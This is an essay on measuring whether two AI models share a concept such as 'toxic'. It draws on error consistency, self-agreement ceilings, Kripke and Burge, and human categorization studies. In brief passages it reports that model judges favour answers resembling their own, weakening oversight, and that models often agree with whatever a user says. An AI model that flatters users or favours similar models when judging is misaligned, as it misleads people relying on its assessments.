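Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to measure whether two systems make mistakes on the same inputs. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Two systems with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and unrelated errors would reach

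$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

by chance. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa with these two shares as the observed and the chance agreement, so it applies to "right" and "wrong" instead of to the labels. Geirhos and colleagues used it to compare 16 image networks with people on altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

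For a yes-or-no concept, two models that are both right or both wrong must have given the same label, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement rate. Error consistency therefore differs from kappa on the labels only in its correction for chance, but this can change the result a lot. Suppose that two models each flag half of the edge cases, each is 90% accurate, and they agree on 85%. Kappa on the labels is 0.70, while error consistency is only 0.17, because most of the agreement comes from both models being right. Kappa is the relevant measure of whether the extensions match, but error consistency is better evidence about whether the models follow the same rule, since shared mistakes are harder to explain otherwise.

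Measuring error consistency also requires correct labels, which are often disputed for edge cases. Using a third model to supply them may bias the result. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models, from a set of 39, judge other models' answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

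Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. For two models with the same flag rate, a kappa of 0.6 is the agreement we would expect if the second copied the first's label on 60% of inputs and labeled the rest at random. They also show that kappa has a lower maximum when the flag rates differ. For example, Haiku and Qwen flagged 22% and 57% of Yue and Vance's comments, so their kappa could not have exceeded 0.35 even if Qwen had flagged everything that Haiku did.

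Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs. Many published differences in how closely vision models match people turned out not to be statistically significant.

Some statisticians object that kappa is too low when one label is rare. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) makes this case and considers alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses. But for our purposes, AC1 is too high when one label is rare. In the earlier example of two models that each flag 2% of inputs, where kappa was 0.49, AC1 is 0.98. The simplest solution is to include roughly equal numbers of edge cases that the models flag and edge cases that they don't, so that the choice of measure hardly matters.

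### How far a model agrees with itself

Two models can't be expected to agree with each other more than each agrees with itself. Near the boundary, a small change in the wording of the question may change a model's answer. A boundary test should therefore ask each model about every edge case several times, wording the question differently each time. The comment itself is best left unchanged, because rewording an insult can make it more or less insulting.

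Let $p_A(x)$ be the share of wordings for which model A flags input $x$, and define $p_B(x)$ likewise. For two wordings chosen independently, A gives the same label both times with probability $p_A^2 + (1-p_A)^2$. A and B give the same label with probability $p_Ap_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. Averaging over the edge cases and expanding the squares gives

$$\text{agreement}(A,B) = \frac{\text{agreement}(A,A) + \text{agreement}(B,B)}{2} - \mathbb{E}\big[(p_A - p_B)^2\big]$$

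The average self-agreement is therefore a ceiling on the agreement between the two models, and the shortfall below it measures how much they differ. Suppose A agrees with itself on 88% of edge cases and B on 84%, while A and B agree with each other on 78%. The ceiling is 86%, so the shortfall is 8 points, and the two models' chances of flagging a comment typically differ by $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 0.28. Without the ceiling, we might have attributed the entire 22% disagreement rate to a difference in the concept.

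Comparing probabilities instead of labels still requires a ceiling. Goel and colleagues designed a version of error consistency, called CAPA, that compares the probabilities two models give to each answer. Its advantage is that 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly the same. But if two identical models give "toxic" a probability of 0.5 on every edge case, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.5, so CAPA is 0, the same as for unrelated models.

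For the same reason, we need to qualify Geirhos and colleagues' claim that zero error consistency implies different strategies. A model that is undecided on every input would have an error consistency of about zero with itself.

Wording can also shift the threshold in one direction instead of adding noise. If "Is this comment toxic?" leads a model to flag more comments than "Would you remove this comment?", its agreement with itself across the two wordings falls, even though it may rank the comments in the same order. Testers should report flag rates for each wording. If two models agree well under one wording and badly under another, the claim of a shared extension holds only for the first wording.

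### How many edge cases are enough

Suppose two models agree on all of 300 independent edge cases of one kind, such as quoted slurs. If the true disagreement rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1%. This bound applies only to quoted slurs drawn in the same way, and not to other kinds of edge cases, such as sarcasm.

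The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 cases come from 30 sentences with ten different names inserted, and the names never affect the labels, there are only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

Agreement on all 300 cases may mean that the cases were too easy, since even a single model often gives different answers to the same true edge case. Checking how often each model changes its answer when a case is reworded, or how close its scores are to the threshold, would help rule this out.

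Showing that two models disagree takes fewer cases than showing that they agree. If they disagree on 120 of 300 edge cases, the estimated disagreement rate is 40%, give or take 5.5 points. Even 50 cases would be enough to show that the rate is far above zero.

### Conveying a concept in words

If two models share a concept, one should be able to convey it to the other. In October 2026, Spangher, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* on 1,270 concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise or whether a story's world is coherent.

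The first model, the transmitter, labels texts according to a prompt that describes the concept. The second, the receiver, sees only the texts and labels, and writes a prompt that could have produced the labels. The transmitter then labels new texts using the receiver's prompt, and the researchers compare these labels with the ones from the original prompt. They compare labels instead of prompts because a receiver can write a prompt that sounds like the rule without being able to apply the rule.

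They ran this with 14 models from five families, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For 321 concepts, transmission reached the level of these rules. For 884, it was still improving as the models became more capable, and for 65 it plateaued below that level. The 65 often depended on identity or social groups, as with a comedian's "comic voice". With GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, none of the 65 reached the level of the simple rules.

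The middle group is the least certain, because "still improving" is only a prediction that larger models will succeed. The last group may be too small, because Spangher and colleagues put a concept there only if the upper confidence limit of its ceiling was below the standard.

Adding examples to the transmitter's message helped surprisingly little. The researchers added two positive and two negative examples for each of 449 concepts. Recovery improved by 0.006 bits on average for two of the models and fell slightly for three smaller ones. Each of the two models recovered about 40 concepts noticeably better, but only four of those concepts were shared, the number expected by chance.

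In the main version of the test, the transmitter does all the labeling, so the test doesn't show whether the receiver applies the concept in the same way. In a smaller comparison on 55 concepts, the receiver labeled the new texts itself, and the shared information fell from 0.052 to 0.040 bits. Both figures are low, corresponding to agreement on about 63% and 62% of texts (chance is 50%) if half the labels are positive and errors are equally common in both directions.

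The poor transmission suggests that a description can seem right yet fail to convey much of a concept's extension. It doesn't prove that the two models have different concepts, since the receiver may have the concept but fail to guess that it is the one being described. Having two models label the same edge cases would be worthwhile before they moderate the same site under one written definition of "toxic".

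### Matching answers on different grounds

Two models can also agree on every case in a test because their different rules give the same answers there, as with the hospital markings on chest X-rays. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the type of camera, since owners usually photograph their pets with phones. It would agree with a network that recognizes the animals themselves until both were shown a wolf photographed with a phone.

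Cases near the boundary don't necessarily expose such differences. A blurry picture of a wolf-like dog is hard for the second network to classify, but if it was taken with a phone, both networks may still call it a pet. The phone picture of a wolf is more informative, although each network can classify it easily. Similarly, a tester who suspects that one model responds to slurs and another to hostility should use friendly comments with slurs and hostile comments without them, even if both models can classify these easily.

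## How much disagreement a shared concept allows

Suppose a boundary test shows that two models agree on every clear case of toxicity and disagree on 5% of the edge cases. Whether they share the concept depends on how much disagreement a shared concept allows, and philosophers' answers range from none to almost any amount.

### The strict standard

Under the strictest standard, a concept either applies or doesn't apply to each possible input, and concepts that differ on even one input are different concepts. A single comment that one model classifies as toxic and the other doesn't would then show that they have different concepts.

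The first premise is false for language models as people use them. Haiku changed some of its labels on a second run, so by this standard it doesn't share a concept of toxicity with itself. We could instead require both models to have the same probability of flagging each comment, but separately trained models would almost never meet that requirement.

Carnap's unicorn example showed that agreement on actual cases isn't enough, so the standard has to cover possible inputs too. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave another example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" supposedly apply to the same animals, but they don't mean the same thing. An imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys would fall under only the first.

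But nobody can test every possible input. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. We assume that by "plus" this person has always meant addition, but all their past answers also fit another function, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

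The right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 if the person meant addition and 5 if they meant quus. Similarly, two models that agree on every comment in a test may follow rules that diverge on some comment outside it. No sample can rule this out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens.

More tests wouldn't solve Kripke's whole problem. He argues that being disposed to answer 125 can't be what makes someone mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions can't define the right answer. A model's weights determine how it would respond to any input, apart from random sampling, so there is a fact about whether two models would always answer alike. But the weights don't determine which answers are mistakes. If some answers are mistakes, two models could have the same concept and still answer differently.

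### When a different answer is a mistake

Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that people can share a concept and misapply it. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The man comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor, who explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts the correction. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some other condition that he called "arthritis". If so, he and the doctor shared the concept even while they disagreed about the thigh.

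Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers such pains in the thigh. There the man's statement would be true and he would have a different concept, although nothing inside him is different. Burge concludes that a person's concepts depend partly on the community whose language they speak, which is a form of *externalism*.

So far we have defined the extension of a model's concept as the set of inputs that the model classifies under it, so a model cannot misapply its own concept. On Burge's view, the extension of "toxic" would instead be the comments that are toxic in the community's sense of the word. Haiku and Qwen could then share the concept and its extension, and still disagree as often as they do because one or both misapply it.

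Rewording a question, as in a boundary test, helps to find slips in a model's answers. But an answer that stays the same under rewording can still be a mistake rather than a sign of a different concept. Burge's patient, for example, would have said that he had arthritis in his thigh however anyone worded the question.

In Burge's story, it matters more that the man accepts the correction. We could show a model the definition, point out the comment it seems to have misclassified, and ask again. However, language models often agree with whatever the user says, so the test needs a control in which the correction is wrong. If the model accepts right and wrong corrections equally often, its acceptance is no evidence that it had the concept all along. It would be better evidence if the model also began to label similar new comments correctly.

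A model might also defer to a written definition from the start. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude and o3 had the same Model Spec to follow but often disagreed about what complied with it. This doesn't show that they had different concepts of compliance, since both may have been trying to apply the same text.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies loan applicants as high risk or not. They argue that its output can mean "high risk" because of its causal history, in which people who already had the concept built the system, trained it on examples and put it to use. We therefore can't tell what the label means from the network's internal workings alone.

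If this is right, any two models that learned "toxic" from human writing would probably share the concept, whatever their probes or latents looked like. But if concepts are shared this easily, knowing that two models share one is less useful to a moderator trying to predict which comments each will flag. Externalism also works best where someone can settle the disputed cases, as doctors can for arthritis. Toxicity has no comparable experts, so when two models disagree, it is often unclear which is mistaken.

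### Similarity instead of identity

Perhaps two models don't need to have the same concept, only similar ones. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a network's activation space, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can only be compared within one space, and that two networks have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same thing in both. Judging similarity would then require knowing when two things mean the same, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid.

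Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. We can run the same inputs through both networks, measure the distance between every two activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. By this measure, two networks represent things in the same way if they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even if one network has more dimensions.

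To test this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four formats, which they compare to the sense organs of different species, and trained five networks on each. Among networks with the same format, the distances between hidden activations always had a correlation above 0.87. For networks with different formats, correlations were above 0.8 for three of the formats and somewhat lower for the fourth.

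The fourth format weakens the case that the networks shared an understanding of color. It replaced the light readings with serial numbers from 001 to 627, which Laakso and Cottrell had assigned in order of color. Networks trained on this format received no information about light, yet their hidden activations were still fairly similar to the others'. All the networks learned from the same labels, which probably explains much of the similarity.

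The reply answers the objection about dimensions, but it doesn't settle whether the concepts have the same extension. All the networks learned the same boundaries, so the experiment couldn't show whether networks with similar distances would draw the same boundaries on their own. Like CKA, the measure is also insensitive to single cases. Each sample contributes to 626 of the 196,251 distances, or 0.3%, so a network could move a bluish purple from one group to the other with hardly any effect on the correlation.

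Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that words with the same meaning apply to the same things, but words with merely similar meanings may not. For example, being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but a comatose person isn't dead. They add that much of the purpose of cognition is to respond differently to similar situations, such as a landscape with a tiger and the same landscape without one. Moderation also requires this, because a slur and a quotation of that slur can be almost identical but call for opposite decisions.

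People's ratings of how typical an item is depend largely on its similarity to other members of the category. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) found that among items with nearly equal typicality as fish (between 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale), the share of people who counted them as fish ranged from 20% to 90%. People counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the animals' typicality predicted.

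Similarity is also not transitive. To adapt one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't similar to explosions. Any standard that tolerates some disagreement has this problem. If a site replaces its model every year and accepts each new model if it disagrees with the previous one on at most 3% of comments, the fifth replacement could disagree with the original on as many as 15%. The site should therefore compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

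Fodor and Lepore even doubt that there is a workable notion of similar extensions. "Male college senior" and "female college senior" seem to apply to similar things, but no one belongs to both groups, so overlap can't be what makes extensions similar. This is a good point about similarity, but moderators want to know how many of the same comments two models will flag, and overlap measures that.

### How much people disagree

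If people share concepts such as "fruit" and "furniture", then sharing a concept must allow at least as much disagreement as we find among people. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again about a month later. For "furniture", the students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about typical members such as chairs and unrelated items such as cucumbers. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

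According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, the students changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time. Such items were common in Hampton's reanalysis, where 324 of the 482 items were each accepted as members by between 5% and 95% of the students. But the lists contained more borderline items than we would meet in everyday life.

Some of this disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than noise. Suppose that students split evenly on an item and that each has a 22% chance of giving a different answer if asked again. Two students picked at random then disagree half the time. By the formula for self-agreement in the section on boundary tests, noise accounts for 22 of these 50 percentage points and stable differences account for the other 28.

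Only some of these differences resemble differences in threshold. Hampton and Passanisi's *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* describes a 2013 study in which Verheyen and Storms began with a model where people order items the same way but differ in how broadly they apply a category. For five of eight categories, the model fit better when they divided people into groups with different orderings. For example, one group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking 40% of the time, while another group did the reverse.

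Hampton and Passanisi tested whether people who judge examples alike also have the same idea of what defines the category. In their first study, students rated how typical various items were of categories such as sports and insects, and how important various features were. Each person's ratings were fairly stable over a week. But across five samples, pairs of people who gave similar ratings to the items were not especially likely to give similar ratings to the features. If models are like people in this respect, comparing two models' explanations of "toxic" will be a poor way to predict whether they flag the same comments.

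Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept people have. They assigned each of 1,799 people one animal or US politician and asked which of two others was more similar to it, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers then used a statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency to group people whose answers followed the same pattern.

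With about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people had the same version was 14 to 70% for animals and 13 to 33% for politicians. A second experiment found similar numbers of versions by asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a seal is graceful. People were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, almost regardless of how many did.

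Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words, but it is unclear what this figure measures. It can't be the average agreement between pairs of people, because on two-choice questions that can't fall noticeably below 50%, however their answers divide.

A more important limitation is that nobody in the study had to decide whether something was a finch. Two people can disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still pick out the same birds in a park. So the study is good evidence that people associate different things with a word, but weak evidence that they apply it differently. Marti and colleagues also expect that more questions, especially about unusual cases, would reveal more versions of a concept.

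### Comparing language models with people

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with data from these and other classic studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used an algorithm to sort each model's internal vectors for the items into clusters, then checked how well the clusters matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times larger.

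The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues used the cosine between the vector for an item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category, "bird", to predict how typical people considered the item. For most models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture human category boundaries but miss the finer structure within categories. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it sounds. Sorting "chair" with the furniture and "apple" with the fruit doesn't test the boundary of either category, because the difficult cases are items like bookends. The vectors can also group items differently from the models' answers. In later work with the same data, Shani found that vectors placed "crowbar" among the birds because the word begins with "crow", but the models probably wouldn't answer that a crowbar is a bird.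 It would be more informative to ask the models McCloskey and Glucksberg's questions several times, and compare the models' disagreements and self-contradictions with the students'.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave Marti and colleagues' similarity task to ten models with 7 billion parameters. They had each model imitate a population of people, either by giving it different personas or by making its answers more random. Most of these populations were less varied than real people, especially when developers had trained the model on human or AI preferences. This suggests that one model's concept stays fairly stable across personas, but we can't infer from it how much two models differ from each other. Each model could give its whole simulated population the same idea of a finch, and that idea could still differ between models.

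The human studies suggest that the strict standard is unreasonable, since people who disagree about whether bookends are furniture can still talk about furniture. But the studies don't give us a percentage of disagreement to allow between models. The amount of disagreement they find depends on how many borderline items the researchers include, and even the disagreement found between people may be a problem for some uses.

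### Setting the limit by the purpose

An obvious alternative is to let the use of a concept determine how much disagreement is acceptable. *Avoiding Conflict* makes a related point about people: speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts. A botanist and a grocer can talk about fruit for years, although only the botanist counts tomatoes. The difference matters once money depends on it, as it did in 1893, when the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. (It decided that they were.)

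For two models, this standard starts from the premise that we compare concepts in order to do something, such as replace one model with another. It adds that some disagreements matter more than others for that purpose. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of a disagreement on input $x$. The expected cost per input is then

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{A(x) \neq B(x)\}\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and the average is over the inputs that the models will actually receive. The models share the concept for this purpose if $L$ is below some limit.

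Weighting disagreements by the harm they do can give a different result from the agreement rate. Suppose a site wants to replace model A. Model B disagrees with A on 4% of comments, all of them mildly rude. Model C disagrees with A on only 2%, but a tenth of these are comments that quote a slur to report abuse, and the rest are mildly rude. If a disagreement about a rude comment does 1 unit of harm and one about an abuse report does 50, the harm per 100 comments is 4 units for B and $1.8 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11.8$ units for C. Model B is the better replacement, although it disagrees with A twice as often.

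The same two models can also agree closely enough for one purpose but not for another. A kappa of 0.9 might be enough for a site where people review every flagged comment. It isn't enough for measuring whether discussions become more toxic as they go on, since Yue and Vance proved that a labeler with this kappa could make a falling trend look like a rising one.

The main objection is that this makes sameness depend on the user's circumstances. If the site dismisses its human reviewers, mistakes have worse consequences, and two models that shared the concept of toxicity might no longer share it, although neither has changed. Two sites could also give opposite answers about the same pair of models, and both would be right. Most people who ask whether two models have the same concept think the answer depends only on the models.

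A defender of the standard can correctly reply that the purpose affects only how serious each disagreement is and how much disagreement is allowed, not how often two models disagree on a given kind of comment. But this concedes most of the objection. The standard defines whether two models are interchangeable for some use, and it would be clearer to call it that.

The distinction matters when the inputs change. The pet detector and the phone-camera detector described earlier are interchangeable for sorting a family's photographs, so they share a concept by the purpose-relative standard. Saying so would mislead anyone who expected them to agree on a phone picture of a wolf. Similarly, a site that has found two models interchangeable on this year's comments would have to test them again when users start to insult each other in a new way.
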